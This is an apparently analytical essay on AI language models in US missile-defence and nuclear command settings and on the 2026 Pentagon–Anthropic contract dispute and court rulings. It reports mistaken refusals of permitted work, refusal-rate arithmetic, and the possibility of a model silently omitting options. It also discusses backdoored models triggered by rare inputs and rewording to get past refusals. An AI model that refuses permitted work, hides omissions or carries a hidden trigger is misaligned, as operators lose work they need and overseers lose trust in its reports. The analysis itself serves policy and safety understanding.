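A rival could mistake an interceptor for an attack. The interceptors in Alaska and California use large three-stage rockets, and some might fly towards Russia to meet a North Korean warhead. Russian officers would have to work out within minutes that these were not nuclear missiles. A hotline call could help, but an automatic system might fire before anyone could make one.

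Space interceptors could also destroy satellites, potentially even those in the highest orbits, according to the American Physical Society. If software launched dozens of interceptors at a false target, China or Russia might fear for its early-warning satellites. Losing those satellites could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike. That country might then put its forces on alert. American sensors could detect the change, and officers could read it as evidence that the original alarm was right.

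Even a successful interception could cause a nuclear explosion. Hitting a missile's engine stops it from reaching its target but may leave the warhead intact, and a North Korean warhead could then fall on China, Russia or Canada. The American Physical Society notes that this would happen during a nuclear war and probably over a thinly populated area. But an explosion on Russian soil just after the United States had fired interceptors could look like an American attack, and Perimeter's sensors were built to detect that kind of evidence.

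In the United States, the same infrared satellites send data to both the attack-warning system and the computers that aim the interceptors, according to the U.S. Army manual. A false track could therefore set off an automatic interception and also alarm the officers who brief the president. If those officers took the firing as confirmation of an attack, they would count the same evidence twice. The briefing should state which sensor data caused the interceptors to fire and whether any independent sensor has also detected a missile.

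Reports on whether the defence worked could also influence the president. If it completely stopped a small attack, the president would have an excellent reason not to rush to retaliate. But debris from a missile hit in its boost phase can confuse the sensors that track surviving warheads, and an exploding warhead can blind them. A display might show five warheads still coming when there is only one. Officers should report such a count as an estimate, especially if the president will use it to decide how to respond.

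Missile defence can also change a rival's plans long before a crisis. Interceptors could more easily stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike than a full Russian or Chinese attack, so those governments might fear that the United States could strike first and use its interceptors against the rest. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, expect space interceptors to provoke destabilising responses, although they think Russia and China could easily get around them. Either country could build more missiles or prepare to launch its existing ones sooner, so defences that give the president more time to decide could leave Russian or Chinese leaders with less.

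## How a developer's limits would work during an attack

A company that supplies a language model to the military can restrict its use by contract or by technical means. The company can pursue a breach of contract afterwards, but the contract won't slow down anyone who is willing to ignore it during an attack. A technical restriction stops the software from doing a forbidden task, so it can hold up something that everyone, including the company, wants done during an attack.

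### Five kinds of limit

The times in this table are estimates, because developers haven't published any.

| Limit | Who can change it | How fast | Can it stop the model from doing a task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company and the government together | Minutes for a one-off waiver, months for a new contract | No |
| Refusals trained into the model | The company, by training a new version | Weeks or more | Yes, though rewording the request may get around it |
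| Filters around the model | Whoever runs them | Minutes to hours | Yes, if they can block requests and not just record them |
| Control of access or updates | Whoever runs the servers or supplies new versions | Minutes to hours for access, weeks or more for updates | Cutting access can, but withholding an update leaves the old version working |
| Staff who approve exceptions | The company | As long as it takes to reach them | Only if the software stays locked until they approve |

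Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls this usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but termination would not undo a strike.

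OpenAI's summary of its Pentagon contract rules out using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the published contract language says only that the model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so the contract may permit some uses that the summary seems to exclude. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if they later change, but the published excerpt cites the directive by date only for its testing requirements, not for human control.

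Trained refusals, by contrast, come from rewarding the model during training for declining certain requests. The model keeps this tendency even on a computer with no connection to the developer. The tendency is also imprecise, because it depends on how closely a request resembles the training examples rather than on the wording of a contract.

Anthropic can remove a refusal from an installed Claude model only by training a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test. Nolan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to obtain an unrestricted version of Claude. Even a successful order under the act would probably take far too long to help during an attack.

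Nolan also reports that Anthropic restricted autonomous weapons and mass surveillance through both its contract and safeguards built into Claude. This is compatible with the court's finding, since a model can refuse some requests by itself even when the company can't enforce its policy. Anthropic hasn't published a list of what its government models refuse.

A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and may block them. Some filters on the commercial version of Claude can intervene in real time. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security agencies, has only a program that gives each prompt a risk score and can't change or block an answer. Anthropic can't see the scores. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own filters for the Pentagon. It could presumably loosen one quickly during an attack, but only if someone at the company knew the filter was causing a problem.

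A company that runs the servers can also cut off access. In the best documented example of how fast access can end, the customer ended it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude with immediate effect after President Trump ordered agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products.

The evidence on staff approval is disputed. Emil Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of their restrictions. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies that the company ever said it wanted a role in approving operations. Even if Michael is right, only the contract would have required the call, because Anthropic had no way to lock the model until someone answered. OpenAI says its security-cleared staff will be "in the loop", but does not say whether they can stop an individual request.

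### Models on classified networks

Claude Gov can work in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). The military gets it through partners such as the software company Palantir. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's uses. No public document shows that Claude is used in the missile warning centres.

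Once Claude is running on these networks, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon originally claimed that the company could disable Claude during an operation. But by August 2026, Anthropic's lack of access was undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government's lawyers were focusing instead on the risk of a corrupted update.

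OpenAI chose almost the opposite arrangement. It provides its models only through the cloud and keeps control of the safety software around them. It doesn't put them on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone, and argues that this prevents their use in fully autonomous weapons. The argument is reasonable for a drone that has to work without a radio link, but weaker for missile defence, where a model in a distant data centre could in principle send instructions to computers on the ground.

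Running the model in the cloud also adds a risk unrelated to the company's policies. If an attack cut the link to the data centre, operators would lose access to the model at once, whereas a copy on a surviving military computer nearby could keep working.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company that accepted "all lawful purposes" kept more technical ability to block requests than the one that insisted on contractual bans. A contract that permits every lawful use therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will perform every lawful task.

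### What could happen after a launch warning

Suppose satellites detect an ICBM launch, and officers use a language model to combine the warning data, help plan an interception and draft options for retaliation. Any delays described in this example are inferred from how the developer's limits work elsewhere. If the model runs on a classified network that the developer can't reach, only its trained refusals could block a task. If it runs in the developer's cloud, filters or a loss of access could also block a task.

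Combining the data is the least controversial of these tasks. Neither Anthropic's two bans nor OpenAI's published terms appear to forbid it, so nobody would need to ask for an exception. The danger is an accidental block, such as a filter stopping a report because it mentions a nuclear attack.

In Blair's timeline, the warning teams have about three minutes to assess the attack warning, and officers could easily waste a minute rewording the request. After one failed attempt, they would do better to switch to the older warning software and the original satellite and radar data. They would lose a convenient summary but still have the evidence.

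The contract matters for the interception mainly if the model itself decides when to fire. If an officer decides, the bans on autonomous weapons shouldn't apply, and Anthropic was reportedly willing to allow missile defence. If the model fires automatically, Anthropic and the Pentagon might disagree about whether destroying an unmanned missile counts as "lethal" autonomous warfare.

The operators and the developer would need to settle in advance how the limits apply during an attack. In the American Physical Society's model, a space interceptor has to leave 45 seconds after the launch of a solid-fuelled ICBM, so the operators would have no time to phone the developer. They might have time to call if the target were a warhead that coasts through space for 20 minutes. Either way, they would lose little if the language model refused, because they would still have conventional fire-control software.

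Drafting retaliation options is the task a model is most likely to refuse because of its training. Touchent met such refusals when asking models directly about a nuclear strike. A government model might behave differently, and the published contract terms don't clearly forbid the task. OpenAI's terms bar the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that require human approval, but if the model drafts a list of options for the president, a person still makes the decision.

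Staff would have roughly six minutes for this work, between the first assessment and the start of the president's deliberation. If the model stayed locked until a company official approved its use, and reaching that official took three minutes, staff would lose half of that time. If nobody answered, they could not use the model at all.

The president would still have the "black book", and STRATCOM's planners could write a small new plan without the model, though more slowly. In a regional nuclear war, where a new option would matter more, there would probably be time to call the company or try another model.

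### Mistaken refusals

A model can also refuse a task that its developer would allow. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. That process is adequate for a health agency's office work but would not help officers who had only a few minutes left.

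Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that after the January 2026 raid in Venezuela, Michael wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened" in the next operation and left American forces at risk. His worry is reasonable, because Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the models "refuse less" when handling classified information, so they may still refuse sometimes. But removing Anthropic's two contractual bans wouldn't prevent these refusals, because they come from training.

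Even a low refusal rate adds up when a task takes many requests. If each request has the same independent chance of a mistaken refusal, then:

*chance of at least one refusal = 1 − (1 − refusal rate)^number of requests*

With a 1% refusal rate and 20 requests, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces the chance to about 2%. By the rule of thumb for missed attacks, the Pentagon would need 3,000 tests without a single refusal to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. Testing for refusals is far easier than testing whether a model can recognise a nuclear attack, because staff can write thousands of realistic requests and most refusals are obvious.

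Michael wants several suppliers on the same terms so that the military has a backup. If two models each refused 1% of requests independently, both would refuse only one request in 10,000. But developers train their models to avoid many of the same subjects, so if one model refuses a request, the other may well refuse it too. Conventional software and plans written in advance are safer backups because this training doesn't affect them.

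When a model openly refuses a request, the operator at least knows to try something else. A model might instead give a vague answer or leave out an option without mentioning it. No public report describes this happening in a military system, but testers could check for it by giving the model a problem with a known list of options and seeing whether it omits any.

### A model that someone has altered

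Michael also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to make things up or ignore instructions. A hacker who broke into the company could in principle do the same. A poisoned model would be more dangerous than one that refused, because the officers would receive a plausible answer and might see no reason to switch to a backup.

In the launch example, an officer with the original sensor data could catch a false or incomplete summary. A subtle change to the targets in a new strike plan would be harder to notice, especially if the lawyers and planners had only a few minutes to check it.

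The installed Claude models can't change by themselves, so a company would have to supply a new version to alter one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version with prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Those tests should catch a model that has become generally worse, but they might miss one trained to fail only after a rare trigger, such as the exact format of a real missile warning.

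Other suppliers pose this risk too. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates.

The military could also compute a digital fingerprint of the model's files, which would change if anyone altered them. A matching fingerprint would show that the model in use was the one that passed the tests, but not that the tests had found every hidden fault. It would also not detect changes to any instructions that a contractor's software adds to each request, which can change the model's answers without changing its files.

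Another precaution is to keep an older version that has worked well and run each new version beside it for months before relying on the new one. The appeals court that ruled for the Pentagon in September 2026 saw a limit to this approach, saying the military can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The point is fair for intelligence analysis or cyber defence, where an outdated model could be a serious handicap. In a warning centre, though, a model that officers have tested in hundreds of exercises may be worth more than a more capable new one.

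## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic spent months negotiating over two restrictions in a contract. In the best-known moment of the dispute, Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military could use Claude to stop incoming missiles in a hypothetical attack on the United States. The two sides disagree about Amodei's answer, and published accounts differ on the date of the exchange and the type of missile.

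### The missile question

Albergotti reported the exchange first, on 24 February 2026, in Semafor. Three more versions followed, two of them from Michael.

| Source | Date of the conversation | Threat | Anthropic's reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, citing people familiar with the administration | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack |
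| A Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing a defence official | January 2026 | An ICBM | The Pentagon could call, and they would work it out |
| Michael on a podcast in March 2026, reported by SecurityWeek | During about three months of talks | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with 90 seconds to respond | Anthropic would make an exception |
| Michael's declaration of 24 March 2026, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | 4 December 2025 | None mentioned in the quoted passage | The Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception |

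The Post credited Semafor with first reporting the meeting, so the first two accounts probably describe the same conversation. Michael's declaration supports Semafor's date.

Anthropic denies that Amodei told officials to ask permission before intercepting a missile. A spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and told Albergotti that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have allowed missile defence. In a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February, Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

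The version of events Michael gave on the podcast partly supports Anthropic, because the company says it offered an exception for missile defence. The two sides still disagree about when the Pentagon would get the exception. An officer with 90 seconds left would have to reach Anthropic first if the company granted exceptions case by case, but not if the contract already allowed missile defence.

Both sides could be partly right. Amodei may have talked on 4 December about a phone call, while the company's written drafts allowed missile defence without one. The two men began exchanging emails and draft contract language that day, and the emails are now in the court record. The emails could show what the drafts allowed, but not what Amodei said aloud.

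Michael objected to exceptions even when Anthropic offered them in advance. After asking about the missile, he asked about a swarm of drones, and by his account Anthropic offered another exception. "Exceptions doesn't work," he said on the podcast, explaining that he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," another Pentagon official told Albergotti.

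The official described a question about shooting the missile down, although the Inquirer's headline refers to a "hypothetical nuclear attack" and the article mentions the time available for a "counterstrike". None of the accounts reports Michael asking whether Claude could help choose or launch a retaliatory nuclear strike.

### Two restrictions and "any lawful use"

The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's restrictions for about two years before the dispute. It began using Claude in 2024 and gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

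The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

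Michael gives a different order of events. He said on the podcast that he first tried to negotiate scenario by scenario, and insisted on "all lawful use" only when that failed. But the court lists the autumn demand among the undisputed facts, so the Pentagon had probably asked for "all lawful use" before the argument about missiles.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to all of the Pentagon's AI suppliers, including Anthropic's competitors. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

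Amodei's case for the ban on autonomous warfare rested on reliability. He wrote to Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. Anthropic also gave the court a moral reason, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

The Pentagon said it had no plans to do what Anthropic wanted to ban. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, in a statement quoted in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026). A week later, Michael said he needed a partner "that'll work with me on autonomous", and gave Golden Dome and a laser that shoots down drones as examples. Parnell may have meant current plans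 and Michael future ones, or they may have meant different weapons. Either way, Anthropic could reasonably think the Pentagon might one day want what the ban covered.

The two sides also seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance. Parnell called it illegal, which would make a separate ban unnecessary. Michael complained that Anthropic didn't want the Pentagon to use its AI to collect public information about people in bulk. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If some bulk collection is legal, an "all lawful uses" contract permits it, but Anthropic's ban might forbid it.

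Neither restriction mentioned nuclear launch. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably cover a model that launched nuclear weapons by itself, but Pentagon policy already requires a human to decide whether to launch them.

### The ultimatum

The Pentagon grew more suspicious of Anthropic after the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. The military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir, and someone at Anthropic later asked Palantir about the model's role. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic says the inquiry was routine. In court, Michael could not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the military's use of Claude. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection before the Pentagon took any action.

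Michael saw the episode as evidence that the Pentagon depended on one supplier. Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Ma. Michael then contacted OpenAI.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave the company until about 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February (5:00 in the court's account, 5:01 in press reports) to accept "all lawful uses".

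Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

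Amodei rejected the demand on 26 February. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest draft was "framed as compromise" but contained legal wording that would let officials ignore the safeguards "at will". Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

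The order also reached the agencies that deal with nuclear matters. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. Court records don't connect any of this work to missile warning or launch decisions.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Michael said in March that OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had all agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

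| Company | Terms in early 2026 | Classified work in early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | In use, but the Pentagon had begun to phase it out |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with published conditions on autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions | Deal reached |
| xAI | All lawful purposes | Deal reached |
| Google | All lawful purposes | Pentagon still working to bring it in |

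OpenAI's conditions make its deal hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's published language on autonomous weapons mostly refers to limits in law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply even where the law and the Pentagon allowed such use. Ma, however, calls the two deals similar. Less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted.

In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March and wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation.

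### The supply-chain-risk designation

The government usually reserves this label for companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Section 3252, the first law Hegseth used, defines the risk as the chance that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about foreign technology in military networks.

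The government's reasons came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk grew during the negotiations when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it supposedly asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In his view, Anthropic's public criticism and the question about the Venezuela raid increased the risk further.

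Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, but the military kept using Claude in the war against Iran.

Hegseth had issued a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company must challenge that kind of designation in a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that the two designations rest on separate legal powers, and that defeating one would not automatically cancel the other.

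On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Under the two rulings, military contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, but federal agencies outside the Pentagon could go back to it.

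### What NSPM-11 changed

While both cases were pending, Trump set a general policy on how much power AI suppliers may have over the military. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and buy it from several companies. It doesn't mention Anthropic or nuclear weapons.

Under the most relevant clause, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies can do this through contract terms "or other means". Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, summarizes the requirement as no "kill switches" (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

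The clause concerns what a company is able to do, so it is an odd fit for the dispute that prompted it. Anthropic can't disable or change Claude once it is installed on a classified network, so the company already seems to meet most of the requirement. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and updates its own filters, so it has more of the technical power that Trump wanted to remove. OpenAI could still comply if its contract required government approval before the company cut off access or made an important change.

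Refusals that a developer trains into a model are harder to classify. They can prevent a use, but the Pentagon tests the model before accepting it, and the company does nothing to it afterwards. A strict official could still argue that a model with too many refusals isn't "steerable", another quality the memorandum requires.

The approval rule also applies to helpful changes. If a filter wrongly blocked a missile report during an attack, the developer might need the government's agreement to loosen it. Officials would surely agree, but they would have to learn about the problem and reply in time. Approving such emergency changes in advance would be safer.

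NSPM-11 also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), describes this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The published text is narrower. It doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use" or directly ban contractual limits, though officials may well apply it the way the firm describes.

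Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system after delivery but not who decides what the military may do with it. He wants Congress to make that decision. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden, thinks the memorandum mostly continues earlier policy. His main doubt is whether the administration will follow its own language on accountability.

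### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The court found that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under Section 3252.

By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than rival models. The only difference left between Anthropic and its competitors was trust, which the government said it had lost because of the company's restrictions, its hostility in the press and its questions about military uses. Lin thought the main reason was Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects.

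In a retaliation case, a company must first show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, but Lin found that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances, and no official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

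The government weakened its own case by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that the company could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, although Hegseth had offered it the choice of accepting them or being designated.

Lin also thought officials hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the military, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. By April the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new cybersecurity model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

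Lin addressed Michael's claim about an "approval role" and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage restrictions. The declaration about calling "in real time" described an offer to make exceptions to those restrictions. This undermines the claim that Anthropic had demanded a general right to approve operations, but it doesn't establish what Amodei said about missiles.

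The ruling doesn't force the Pentagon to accept a developer's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her earlier order said it could stop using Claude by any lawful means. She objected to penalties that went far beyond ending a contract, especially the ban on unrelated business with military contractors.

### The appeals court's ruling

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national-security risk under the 2018 law.

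Lin had noted that Anthropic could do nothing to a model already on a military network. But the majority's conclusion was about continuing to use Claude, and the military would also need new versions, which Anthropic trains. A buyer that depends on regular updates has to trust the supplier for as long as it uses the product, even if no copy has a kill switch.

That is true of any supplier of advanced AI, because they all train their own new versions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought the defense secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. The judges only had to decide whether Hegseth had enough support for treating sabotage of Claude by Anthropic as a serious risk, not whether Anthropic would do it.

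The judges also explained the designation differently from Lin, who traced it to Anthropic's public criticism. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the D.C. Circuit panel's April order, which called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. The panel's September opinion begins with the company's refusal to relax its contractual bans. If the refusal was the cause, the designation looks more like a purchasing decision and less like punishment for speech. The majority found no violation of the Constitution.

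Differences between the laws may explain part of the split. Section 3252 requires a risk from an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American company with a security clearance, while the 2018 law refers to a risk from "any person". Lin also had to judge Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which were much broader than the exclusion before the appeals court.

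Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes in its summary that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That was the majority's view, so the word "not" is probably missing from the summary.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

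By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026) argued that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Until it acts, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. The ruling does not restore Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, which Lin struck down. The government's appeal against Lin's first order in March had been on hold in another appeals court until the Washington judges ruled.

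## Whether a developer's limits should hold during an attack

Judge Lin ruled on whether the government had punished Anthropic illegally, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on whether Hegseth had stayed within his powers. Neither court decided whether a developer's limits should hold during an attack. The government and Anthropic each have an answer to that question, and a third group wants Congress to set the rules. Supporters of the three positions agree on more than they appear to in public.

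### The government's argument

Emil Michael has made this case most often. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only officials who answer to voters should decide how the country uses force.
2. A limit that can block a military action gives part of that decision to a company.
3. Nobody can write a list of exceptions that covers every possible attack.
4. The military should therefore buy only models that it can use for every lawful purpose.

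Almost everyone accepts that government officials should decide whether to use force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan but has criticised both sides, warns in *Clawed*, published in Hyperdimensional, that control by the government isn't always control by the people. That is true, but it gives Anthropic little support because Amodei wasn't elected either.

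Accountable officials can also agree to limits. Ball points out that Trump's officials had the chance to review Anthropic's restrictions when they expanded the contract in 2025, and accepted them. Michael can fairly reply that a later official must be free to change course, but officials usually do that by renegotiating the contract or ending it.

The power a limit gives the company depends on the kind of limit. Anthropic's contract terms couldn't stop Claude from doing a task, but they could make a careful officer hesitate to use Claude. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that the contract he inherited had 25 pages of restrictions, including a ban on planning strikes. A commander who read that before an operation might well leave Claude out of it. But once an attack began, the company could do little about a breach. The procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by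 Contract* that disputes over government contracts take months or years and usually end in a payment. Trained refusals and filters can block a task immediately, so the government's worry applies mainly to them.

The point about exceptions is the best part of the argument. Michael said he couldn't know "every exception for a three-million-person department". *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), by a military blogger who once planned operations in Kabul, compares Anthropic's terms with the "national caveats" that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. In its example, a district has 2,500 allied troops, but commanders can send only 100 of them into combat.

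That comparison fits 25 pages of restrictions much better than the two bans Anthropic ended up defending. In a CBS interview transcribed by Versolexis, Amodei said that the banned uses were 1% of the total and that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody in the field had run into the limits. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ordinary use doesn't include a missile attack on the United States.

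The two sides could also write exceptions by category. An exception for "defence against any unmanned object approaching American territory or forces" would cover both Michael's hypersonic missile and his drone swarm. It would still leave gaps, as the law does, because neither the two sides nor Congress can predict the next 20 years. In a situation nobody foresaw, the military may use the model under "all lawful purposes" but not under a ban with exceptions. Much of the dispute is about which default is safer, and the answer could easily differ from one use to another.

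Even if all the premises are true, they only show what the Pentagon should buy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the government in this case, accepts that a company may "decline its business" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

### The developer's argument

Anthropic's case also has several steps:

1. Today's models are too unreliable for some military uses.
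2. The company that trains a model knows its weaknesses best.
3. An attack leaves little time to catch an error, and some errors are irreversible.
4. Limits on those uses should therefore hold during an attack too.

Amodei doesn't want to ban autonomous weapons forever, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making its models reliable enough for this use, but the Pentagon did not accept. A limit based on unreliability should end when the models become reliable enough, so it needs a test for that, which Amodei's statement doesn't give.

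The Pentagon can reply that an unreliable model may still be better than the alternative. Suppose 100 drones attack a base at night. Soldiers would stop 20, and a laser controlled by a language model would stop 70 but occasionally fire at a friendly helicopter. A commander might reasonably choose the laser.

However, the military usually has an alternative to a language model. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often with older software that follows fixed rules. If that software would stop 65 of the drones and make fewer mistakes, the language model adds very little. The Pentagon would have to show that the model performs better than the older software, which is much harder than showing that it performs better than a sleepy soldier.

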